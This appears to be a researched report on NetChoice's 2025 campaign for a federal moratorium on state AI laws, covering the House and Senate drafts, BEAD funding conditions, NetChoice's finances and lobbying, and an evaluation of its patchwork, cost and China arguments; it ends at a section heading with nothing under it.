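# NetChoice's campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

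## What was the moratorium, and what is NetChoice?

In May and June 2025 NetChoice, a Washington trade association of internet and technology companies, urged Congress to bar states and cities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House of Representatives passed this moratorium on May 22 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate rewrote the moratorium in June, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. The House accepted the Senate's bill, and Trump signed it on July 4, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery recounts in *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. NetChoice has continued to support the same aim by other means.

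The legal term for that aim is preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject. Congress often replaces the state rules with federal ones, but in 2025 there was no general federal AI law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium in committee, admitted this gap. He told colleagues that Congress "needs to get its act together" and that nobody wanted the ban to run for the full ten years (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*).

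Hendrix traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, who in May 2024 proposed a "learning period" with few new AI rules, state or federal. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the phrase at a hearing in May 2025 and asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was not sure what that meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great.

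Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they put the moratorium into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, a reconciliation bill may not contain provisions that don't affect the budget, or that affect it only as a by-product of some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on what qualifies, and a provision needs her approval to pass by simple majority, as The Hill explains in *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, so its sponsors had to tie it to spending or revenue, and much of the drafting between May and July was an attempt to do that.

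### The House version: a direct ban

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) contained the moratorium, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). For ten years from enactment, no state or local government could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definition of automated decision systems was broad enough to include an ordinary credit-scoring formula. It covered any process based on statistics, data analytics or machine learning that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences a human decision.

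Under the moratorium, states could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to ease the adoption of AI, for example by speeding up permits. Finally, they could enforce requirements that treated AI the same as other technology doing a comparable job, and charge reasonable, cost-based fees.

It is doubtful how much these exemptions would have saved. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* interpreted them as letting general laws, such as a ban on deceptive business practices, still apply to AI. But apart from the criminal-penalty exemption, the House drafters joined the conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. Read literally, the text would have spared a general consumer protection law only if that law's main purpose was also to promote AI, and no such law has that purpose.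 A court might well have avoided such an odd result. Still, when Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a compromise at the end of June, they replaced the crucial "and" with "or" (*Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, from Senator Blackburn's office).

Since May 2024 the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act has required certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and other businesses to do so if a consumer asks. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, listed the act among the laws that the moratorium would have blocked (Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). Under the House version, Utah could have kept the act on its books but could not have enforced it until 2035, with no way to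 avoid the ban. Cantwell's list also includes the right to opt out of automated profiling, which 17 states grant in their privacy laws. Under the moratorium's exemption for criminal penalties, a state could still have prosecuted someone for spreading sexually explicit deepfakes, but Cantwell expected victims to lose the right to sue that some states give them.

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published the text of the moratorium on a Sunday, and the committee approved it early the following Wednesday, May 14. The vote was 29 to 24, after Democrats failed to remove the moratorium, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The full House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, the trade publication CIO Dive reported, but the bill was an entire tax and spending package, so the vote is poor evidence of how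 many members wanted the moratorium. In June, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, announced that she would vote against the bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium still in it.

To justify the ban under the Byrd Rule, Guthrie argued that state AI laws could endanger the $500 million project. The argument was weak because the money would have bought software for one federal department, while the ban would have covered nearly every state rule on AI, regardless of who used it. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents all the state legislatures, told Congress that the ban broke the Byrd Rule.

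### The Senate version: a condition on money

On June 5 Cruz published a different version. It replaced the direct ban with a requirement that states suspend their AI rules to qualify for federal money, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The money came through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service, much of it to rural areas. Cruz's text added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure.

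The threat extended well beyond the new money to the original BEAD funds, which the Commerce Department had already "obligated", or legally committed to particular states. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the June 5 text would let the department "deobligate" those funds, or take back the commitment, if a state regulated AI. Utah, whose share was $317 million, would no longer have faced a flat prohibition, but it could have lost that sum for enforcing its disclosure act.

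The Senate version made the moratorium a condition on a grant, which is at least part of a spending decision. On June 21 the parliamentarian, MacDonough, found that this was enough to meet the Byrd Rule. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) describes the ruling as a surprise.

Cruz released another draft on June 25. He now called the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years. A summary from his Senate Commerce Committee, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, presented it as voluntary. A state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws "if - and only if" it chose to take part of the new $500 million. A state that took the money would also have to buy AI infrastructure on terms at least as good as those the federal government negotiated. By this account, Utah could have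 declined the new money and kept both its disclosure act and its $317 million.

Cantwell replied that the draft did no such thing and went through its clauses one by one in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The funding bar applied to money under "this section", which meant the whole BEAD statute. It also applied when a state passed money on to the companies that would build the broadband networks, which no state had yet done. So Utah's $317 million, though already committed, would have stayed frozen until the state certified that it was complying with the pause. Every state would have had to certify this in its regular BEAD reports, even if it wanted none of the new money. If Utah refused, the Commerce Department could have taken the grant back and offered it again with the pause as a condition.

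Cruz's office answered that all BEAD funds were already obligated and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that reply and a post by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs BEAD. Lutnick promised "a single national standard for AI" and an end to "the chaos of 50 different state laws". An optional program could achieve this only if every state opted in. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, inferred in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that the department might use the draft's loose wording to withhold money from states that refused.

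Cantwell had the better case on the wording. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the plain text covered all $42.45 billion. They thought a court would most likely agree, though it might not, and added that an amendment could fix the problem.

MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, reopened the question by asking Cruz to rewrite the provision, Cantwell told reporters on June 26. Cruz's office declined to discuss private consultations. The next day MacDonough approved the provision on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. The bill had to state plainly that the older BEAD money was not tied to the provision, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). That requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the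 June 25 draft had already settled the point.

A new text followed the same day. The Center for American Progress itself said that it dealt with nearly every problem the think tank had found. The conditions in the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, which also cut the moratorium from ten years to five, bind only states that have received some of the new money, so Utah, for example, could have refused it and lost nothing.

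If a state took any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws, the Commerce Department could have withdrawn its older BEAD grant too. Cruz's office acknowledged this, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The bill set aside $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating contracts, and an even split of the rest among 50 states comes to $9.5 million each. Utah would have put $317 million at risk for roughly that much. Cantwell maintained to the end that Lutnick could force states to take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did, but Cruz's office said she was "still wrong".

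### NetChoice's members, money and lawsuits

NetChoice began as a coalition of online businesses that wanted fewer legal barriers to e-commerce. Its stated mission is to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression", and its *About Us* page credits the internet's success to "light-touch regulation". Steve DelBianco is its president. Its board includes Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Patrick Hedger, its director of policy, described NetChoice to the White House science office in October 2025 as an association of "leading internet businesses" (Hedger (2025), in *Comment for the Record*).

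Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are among the largest developers of AI. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* lists both as members of NetChoice, along with the social network X. Issue One campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies and opposed the moratorium, but the membership is not in dispute.

A trade association's members may not all share its position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes Google and Meta under their own names, alongside NetChoice, but does not include X. AI developers did not all agree either. Cantwell's list of opponents, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), includes Anthropic, based on an op-ed.

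NetChoice's tax filings show that its revenue grew very fast. ProPublica's *Netchoice* entry lists revenue of $1.5 million in 2018 and $3.2 million in 2020. Revenue jumped to $14.6 million in 2021 and $34.1 million in 2022, before falling to $15.3 million in 2023. For 2024, the nonprofit database Impala, in *NetChoice*, gives $22.6 million. Nearly all of this counts as "contributions", a heading that can include membership dues. The published figures do not identify the contributors, so it is unknown how much Google or Meta paid. One known payment is about $519,000 that NetChoice received in 2022 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a fellow trade group.

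NetChoice gives some of its money to other organizations. In 2024 it gave $580,000 to Patriot Voices, a conservative group that former senator Rick Santorum co-founded and that opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. This was more than three quarters of what Patriot Voices raised that year. In 2023 NetChoice gave the Stop Child Predators Coalition $210,000, which was all the money the coalition raised that year. Issue One found both grants in tax filings. Neither grant has a documented link to the AI moratorium, but they show that NetChoice pays for advocacy under names other than its own.

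NetChoice is best known for suing states. Its revenue jumped in 2021, the year it and the Computer and Communications Industry Association challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The filings do not show whether the lawsuits caused the increase. By November 13, 2026, when NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring warning messages on websites, its site listed 27 cases against 18 states, including Utah, and the city of Chicago. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), which announced the suit, argues that the state cannot make private websites deliver its messages. Older suits concerned internet sales taxes in six states and a Maine law on minors' use of online services, which Maine repealed in 2010 after NetChoice won an injunction.

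Lawsuits of this kind challenge one statute at a time, usually after a legislature has passed it. A moratorium would have stopped AI laws across the country at once. Arnold and Bullock thought the Senate's wording in late June would probably let private parties enforce the moratorium. If so, an AI company facing a state lawsuit could have cited the moratorium as a defense, or asked a federal court in advance to declare that the state's law could not be enforced against it.

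## What did NetChoice do to get the moratorium passed?

NetChoice published three press statements supporting the moratorium in May and June 2025, and wrote to the Senate shortly before the vote. It made largely the same argument throughout, that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American AI companies. In May it congratulated House Republicans who already supported the moratorium, and in June it asked senators not to drop it.

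### Two statements to the House

Patrick Hedger, the director of policy, was the first to speak for NetChoice, on Monday, May 12. His statement is undated, but NetChoice wrote in it that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had released its text "last night", and Guthrie published that text on Sunday, May 11. The committee took up the bill on Tuesday in a session that lasted 26 hours, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). By Wednesday, Cruz was describing talks in the Senate about its own wording, and a coalition of Democratic state lawmakers had come out against the moratorium.

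Hedger thanked Guthrie and the committee, and said that America could not lead in AI if red tape held innovators back before they got started. As evidence of the danger, NetChoice cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislatures had proposed that year. Hedger's only request, which went beyond the moratorium, was for the 119th Congress to "ultimately" pass an AI law based on the 2024 report of the bipartisan House AI Task Force. That Congress sits until January 2027, and the moratorium would have lasted until 2035. Hedger did not explain why states should stay out of AI regulation for eight years after his target date for a federal law.

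Zach Lilly, NetChoice's deputy director of state and federal affairs, spoke for the association on May 21, the day before the House passed the bill. An Energy and Commerce subcommittee was holding a hearing that morning on AI regulation and American leadership. In *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, NetChoice applauded the committee for advancing a "10-year moratorium" and offered to work with lawmakers on a federal package. Lilly did not ask members to vote for the bill. He recommended the task force's report as a guide to "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may launch new products without first getting approval and that the law should deal with "real harm, not hypothetical fears".

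NetChoice also argued on May 21 that 50 sets of rules would make it harder for "little tech", meaning startups, to "outrun the big guys". NetChoice's members include Google and Meta, which are among those big companies. The argument could still be right, but Google and Meta would have had trouble making it themselves.

While Congress was considering the moratorium, NetChoice also opposed individual state AI bills. It asked Governor Kathy Hochul of New York to veto the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, partly because it would add to the patchwork of state laws. It also opposed a New York bill that would have required warning labels on generative AI products. NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists nine posts from the May 21 statement through the letter to the Senate. Judging by their titles and opening lines, three are about the moratorium and three are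 about the two New York bills.

### A statement and a letter to the Senate

The first sign that NetChoice had turned to the Senate was its *Senate* statement, published after the parliamentarian's ruling on the Byrd Rule. *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate* (Hendrix, 2025) dates that ruling to Saturday, June 21. NetChoice wrote that the parliamentarian had ruled "this weekend", so it probably published the statement between June 21 and Monday, June 23.

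This time Amy Bos, NetChoice's director of state and federal affairs, explicitly asked the Senate to "keep this big, beautiful provision in the reconciliation package". She repeated the warnings about a patchwork of state laws and China, but put more emphasis than Hedger or Lilly had on what Congress would do next, arguing that a pause would give it room to write national rules that protected Americans and helped companies innovate.

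Bos's statement mentioned that the Senate was considering a pause in state regulation, but not broadband or that a state could lose money by refusing the pause. Senators were by then fighting over how much BEAD money was at stake. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee tried to answer the objection. Its late June *ICYMI* release called the program optional and maintained that a participating state could keep its technology-neutral laws on privacy and child safety.

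NetChoice then wrote to the Senate under its own name. The letter is known from a three-sentence summary on NetChoice's website, which gives no date. The site lists its AI posts in date order, and the letter falls between Bos's statement and an item from the week of July 4. Since the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, NetChoice almost certainly sent the letter in the last ten days of June.

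In the summary, NetChoice urged senators to support the "temporary pause" in the reconciliation bill. It argued that state laws would create "an impossible compliance burden", while a pause would let startups work on their products instead of on 50 regulatory frameworks and give the federal government time to develop a national approach. The summary does not identify which Senate draft NetChoice meant, and NetChoice may have written it before or after Cruz and Blackburn cut the moratorium to five years at the end of June.

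### From "10-year moratorium" to "temporary pause"

In their May statements, Hedger called the measure a moratorium and Lilly called it a "10-year moratorium". In June, Bos called it a "temporary pause", and NetChoice used the same phrase in its summary of its letter. Neither mentioned how long the pause would last, though the Senate text still provided for ten years when Bos spoke. A reader who saw only the June material could easily have imagined a delay of a year or two.

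The Senate's redrafting partly excuses the new phrase, because a state that suspends its rules in return for a grant is closer to pausing them than a state under a flat federal ban. But other supporters of the Senate version kept the old wording. On June 24, the Consumer Technology Association urged Senate leaders to "preserve the 10-year moratorium" (CTA, 2025). Two days later, the National Venture Capital Association wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, in support of "the 10-year moratorium" (NVCA, 2025).

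NetChoice did not come up with the softer phrase "temporary pause" on its own, either. Cruz used it in his draft of June 25, a few days after Bos. The American Innovators Network, a startup group, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also used it in endorsements that Senate Commerce Committee staff collected. Most likely, some supporters had come to see the ten-year length as a weakness. The phrase also suited the argument Bos was now stressing, since a pause to let Congress act sounds reasonable if Congress is expected to act soon.

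NetChoice also changed how it described its one statistic. Hedger said in a statement that legislatures had "proposed more than 1,000 bills". By May 21 NetChoice was calling these 1,000 "regulations introduced", and in June it wrote of keeping "more than 1000 regulations" from crushing America's AI lead. A proposed bill doesn't regulate anyone, so the June wording made the existing burden sound much heavier than the original count could show.

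NetChoice was also vague about existing laws. It described the measure as a moratorium on state "rules" and "legislation", and later as a pause on "regulation". The Consumer Technology Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce specified that the moratorium would stop enforcement, and the National Retail Federation said explicitly that it covered "both future and existing" laws. The House bill would have stopped Utah from enforcing its existing AI disclosure act, but someone who heard of a moratorium on legislation might reasonably have thought that Utah could keep enforcing it.

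### Lobbying disclosures

Besides issuing press statements, a trade association can hire firms to lobby Congress. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, these firms must report each quarter on their paid contacts with Congress for each client. On the form, the firm gives a single estimate of its income from that client, rounded to the nearest $10,000, as in a *Lobbying Report* (2025) for a different client. The firm lists the issues and the lobbyists separately, and does not say how much of the income was for each issue.

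S-3 Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reported $60,000 from NetChoice for April to June 2026, a year after the moratorium fight. This is the closest definite figure for NetChoice's lobbying payments. NetChoice's client record with S-3 in the Senate's database dates from November 2021, so S-3 was probably working for it in 2025 as well.

S-3 named four lobbyists on the account, all of them former government staff:

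- Matt Bravo directed floor operations for Steve Scalise when Scalise was the House majority whip, and also worked for the Energy and Commerce Committee, which later wrote the House moratorium.
- Kate Dickens was chief of staff to Mark Kirk, a former Republican senator from Illinois.
- Olivia Kurtz was chief of staff to Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican.
- Kristi Remington was a deputy assistant attorney general.

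The lobbyists contacted both the House and the Senate. S-3 listed AI only in general terms, at the end of a list of technology issues that included antitrust, Section 230 and several bills on children's use of the internet. The report therefore doesn't show how much of the $60,000 was for work on AI. A quarterly total from 2025 wouldn't show this either, even if the lobbyists had named the moratorium or H.R. 1, the bill's number in the House. Because the 2026 report covers only what NetChoice paid one firm in one quarter, it doesn't establish what NetChoice spent in the second and third quarters of 2025, or on which bills.

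Four quarters of lobbying at $60,000 each would cost NetChoice $240,000, about 1 percent of its 2024 revenue. By comparison, eleven large technology companies and their leading trade associations together spent an average of more than $230,000 a day on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One (2026). NetChoice's public statements would not add to its total, because the act does not count material distributed to the public as a lobbying contact.

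NetChoice's members spend far more under their own names. Issue One calculated that eight large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and X, spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. It connected the second quarter's spending with the push for the moratorium, and some of the money doubtless did go toward it. But these totals cover everything the companies lobbied on and exclude NetChoice's own spending. They are evidence about the wider industry campaign and do not show how much of it NetChoice organized or paid for.

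### Coalition letters and the list of supporters

NetChoice is not known to have signed any 2025 coalition letter supporting the moratorium. The largest such letter went to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, on June 9. In it, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers said they "strongly support the proposed 10-year moratorium" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Five other national associations signed, including those for oil producers, meat companies and food equipment makers, along with nearly 200 state and local business groups, mostly chambers of commerce.

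No national technology association signed the letter, so NetChoice's absence from it means little. The Chamber seems to have wanted to show senators that ordinary businesses in their own states cared about the issue. The Chamber also argued, as NetChoice's statements did not, that other states' laws would affect even a state with no AI rules, because companies would design one product for the whole country to meet those laws. It also offered survey evidence that NetChoice did not. According to a 2024 Chamber report, a quarter of small business owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance worries.

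NetChoice is one of 41 supporters of the moratorium listed by the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee did not explain what a group had to do to get on the list. All of the Chamber letter's national signers are on it, so the committee probably compiled it at least partly from letters and public endorsements. In that case, Bos's statement or NetChoice's own letter would have been enough to get NetChoice listed. The committee also published a selection of supporters' statements, but did not quote NetChoice.

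A Politico update of June 26, reproduced in Mostly Medicaid's *Senate GOP dealt major blow on megabill health care plans* (2025), named NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Alliance as major technology groups that had strongly supported the Senate language. The committee's list is incomplete, since it omits the Business Software Alliance.

Two other trade associations that backed the House moratorium are also missing from it. One is the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice's partner in the Florida and Texas lawsuits. On May 13, the day after Hedger's statement, CCIA (2025) published a short comment from its president, Matt Schruers. He said he was "encouraged" by the proposal and that a consistent approach would keep American developers competitive, but he did not ask Congress to do anything.

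The other is INCOMPAS, which represents internet companies and competitive network operators. It wrote to Guthrie in support of the AI provision, as NetChoice later wrote to the Senate. In a statement on May 19, INCOMPAS (2025) gave the bill its "strongest endorsement". Its chief executive, Chip Pickering, praised the $500 million for federal computer systems and the "critical temporary moratorium". Pickering called the ten-year ban temporary about a month before Bos did, when the House bill was still a flat prohibition.

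## Do NetChoice's arguments for the moratorium hold up?

NetChoice was right that states were proposing AI laws at a growing rate and that differing laws cost companies money. But nobody knows how much, and neither version of the moratorium would have replaced those laws with a national standard.

### How many state AI laws were there?

NetChoice's figure of more than 1,000 AI bills was fair but generous. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025 up to November 21, compared with 635 in 2024. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts any bill related to AI, including those on study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) counted only about 550 bills on May 14, two days after NetChoice first used its figure. NCSL's total for the year later passed 1,000.

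Most of these bills failed. By MultiState's count, states had enacted 136 of them by late November. PYMNTS reported that an NCSL official put the number at about 100. The Congressional Progressive Caucus gives the same total, across 38 states.

MultiState found that even among the 136 enacted laws, 110 put no mandate on private developers, who build AI systems, or on private "deployers", who use them in their business. Of those, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 bound only public bodies, and 26 contained no mandate at all. The remaining 26 of the 136 laws impose duties on private companies. MultiState classed ten of these as rules for developers, and six of the ten concern chatbots that act as companions or pose as health professionals. Most of the other 16 apply to a single trade or use, such as health insurance or food delivery.

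Narrower trackers show the same thing. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, counts 210 bills that could affect private companies, excluding those that merely mention AI or change criminal law. According to the report, about 30 percent of the bills in NCSL's larger collection set any obligation for industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, checked the bills directly for *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*. He judged that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest set no specific requirements for developers.

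When NetChoice wrote in June of "more than 1000 regulations crushing" America's AI lead, those regulations did not exist. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* makes the same error when it refers to "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up across the nation". Supporters could fairly answer that the moratorium was meant to stop bad bills before they passed, so the number of bills is a useful warning, though that argument concerns laws states might pass rather than laws they already have.

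### Do conflicting laws raise costs?

Strictly speaking, two laws conflict when a company cannot obey both. NetChoice called state AI laws "conflicting" in its statements of May 21 and June, but gave no example.

Many of the 2025 laws differ without conflicting. For example, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas all restricted insurers' use of AI to deny coverage for treatment. Nebraska forbids insurers' reviewers from denying care solely on the basis of an algorithm. Texas forbids them from letting an automated system make the decision, and Maryland also requires performance reviews and audits. An insurer that left every denial to a clinician and audited its software as Maryland requires could probably operate in all three states.

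Hiring software is a harder case. New York City requires employers to compare how often a system selects people from different demographic groups, while Colorado's 2024 AI law requires an impact assessment without naming a measure. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that such rules may push a system toward incompatible definitions of fairness. An employer might also buy one component audited for New York and another documented for Colorado, and no regulation explains how to combine the audit with the documentation. Employers therefore face duplicated work and uncertainty, even if a careful one could obey both laws.

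Privacy law gives some idea of how companies cope with differing state rules. Twenty states had general consumer privacy laws in force by January 2026, with no federal equivalent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a national company follows California's rules everywhere and then has to reconcile twenty definitions of terms such as "sale" and "sensitive data". Complying with fifty laws therefore costs much less than fifty times as much as complying with one, though the strictest state may end up setting the rule for the whole country.

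The largest cost estimates come from Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. They used an economic model to extend the Common Sense Institute's forecast for Colorado's law to the whole country. If small businesses invested a little less in AI, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If productivity also fell by 1 percent, as the institute predicted for Colorado, the losses could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030.

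But in this scenario Colorado's requirements apply everywhere, so there is no patchwork of state laws. Crenshaw and Richards estimated the cost of strict regulation, which a strict federal law would also impose. The scenario also differed from what happened. No state enacted a law like Colorado's in 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed the closest attempt, and Colorado postponed its own law until June 2026.

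The App Association (2025), a trade group for small developers, relied on an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That figure has the same weakness, because the EU sets common rules for its member states.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart, who endorsed the pause, looked at California's official cost estimates for its new privacy rules. The state expected a risk assessment to take each company 120 hours and cost $6,768 in the first year. Changing software so that consumers could opt out of automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810. In later years, companies would pay 15 to 30 percent of the first-year cost. Rinehart suspected these figures were too low. He asked three chatbots for their own estimates, most of which were higher, and called all the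 estimates "heroic".

The patchwork argument depends on how much it costs a company that already complies with one state's AI law to comply with a second, different one. Neither side seems to have published that figure. The App Association conceded that the "full economic impact remains uncertain" in a comment that S&P Global quoted.

### Do small firms suffer most?

This is the most convincing of NetChoice's arguments. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it is a heavier burden for small companies. By California's estimates, the two tasks together could cost nearly $40,000 in the first year, which would matter to a five-person startup but not to Google. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that differing state laws protect the largest technology companies from competition, because those companies have compliance departments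 bigger than whole startups.

In a 2025 Chamber poll, 65 percent of small business owners were worried about the costs of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points from 2024, CIO Dive reported. A third said they would cut back on AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's or California's. These are fears about future laws, and the question about costs covered more than AI. In the same poll, 82 percent of small firms that used AI had taken on staff in the previous year, so state laws had evidently not done them severe harm yet.

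Legislators can also exempt small companies. California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, requires only large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. A moratorium would have treated that law the same as one that burdened every startup in the state.

State legislators were already responding to complaints about cost. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, by the startup lobbying group Engine, quotes Connecticut's chief innovation officer telling legislators that an AI bill could create a "prohibitive barrier" for new companies. Connecticut's Senate cut its main AI bill back to little more than transparency rules, and even that version did not become law. Texas removed many private-sector mandates from its bill. NetChoice could reasonably have replied that a startup can't send someone to argue in 50 state capitals, but it had no figures on how many startups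 had closed, moved or dropped a product because of state AI laws.

### Do state rules help China?

Chinese developers work under one national set of rules, while American companies may face different ones in each state. If that slows American companies down, Chinese ones gain. Fortune makes the argument in this form, but concedes that China's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". The comparison therefore supports a single set of American rules, strict or otherwise, rather than the absence of rules that the House moratorium would have produced for most purposes.

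NetChoice offered no evidence that a state law had delayed an American model or helped a Chinese one. Its argument is weakest for the companies that build the most advanced models, because few state laws applied to them when NetChoice made its case. SB 53 was not yet law, and New York's governor had not decided whether to sign the RAISE Act. The argument is somewhat stronger for businesses that use AI, since rules like Colorado's could slow AI adoption, but that depends on the same uncertain cost estimates.

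Republican governors who opposed the moratorium rejected the idea that they had to choose between regulation and growth. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas argued that states like hers were curbing AI's "worst excesses while also encouraging its growth", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

### Would a pause help Congress to act?

Obernolte called the moratorium a stopgap. He had told colleagues in March 2025 that Congress had limited time to solve the problem "before the states get too far ahead", according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. The concern is sensible because once a state has passed a law and companies have paid to comply with it, both have less reason to accept a different federal law.

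But lack of time does not explain why Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law. A bill cleared committee in 2022 and went no further. Another failed in 2024 because members disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts. A pause would not have settled that dispute. It might even have made agreement harder, because companies that want relief from state laws have a strong reason to accept a federal law in exchange, and the moratorium would have given them that relief before any federal law passed.

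Blackburn said on the Senate floor on July 1 that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Blackburn listed privacy and AI bills that Congress had not passed and added that states had passed such laws. Chelsea Canada of NCSL likewise told a conference that Congress's inaction was a key reason for the states' activity.

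Adam Thierer, who had proposed the original "learning period", noted that Congress had used moratoria before to protect new technology. Supporters often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress (2025) replied that the act covered one well-defined activity, while the AI moratorium covered nearly everything states might do about AI. The Center preferred the approach in the failed privacy bills, which would have replaced some state laws with a federal standard and left others in place.

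A year later, Congress was still at an early stage. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Within weeks, 203 state legislators had signed a letter against that provision, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). This slow progress suggests that the wait for Congress to act was likely to be closer to ten years than NetChoice's phrase "temporary pause" implied, though it doesn't prove that a pause would have failed, since none took effect.

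### Would the moratorium have ended the patchwork?

The House version would have made state AI law only partly uniform. Most civil rules on AI would have become unenforceable, with no federal rules to replace them. But states could still have enforced criminal penalties, which differ from state to state. A determined legislature might also have rewritten a civil rule as a criminal one, so businesses could have ended up with fewer rules but harsher punishments.

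The Senate version was worse on this count. By the end of June it bound only states that took some of the new $500 million. California, with more AI laws and a bigger market than most, had little reason to give up its laws for a small share of that money. If California refused, companies selling across the country would still have had to obey its rules, and NetChoice's members would still have faced much of the patchwork they complained about. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also expected the compromise text to lead to many lawsuits, which would create a new patchwork.

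The June 5 draft would have put much more pressure on states because it threatened their existing broadband grants. In a June 30 letter to senators, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) still objected to the funding condition. He argued that it forced states to choose between regulating AI and extending broadband to people without it (Venzke, 2025).

### What did the states object to?

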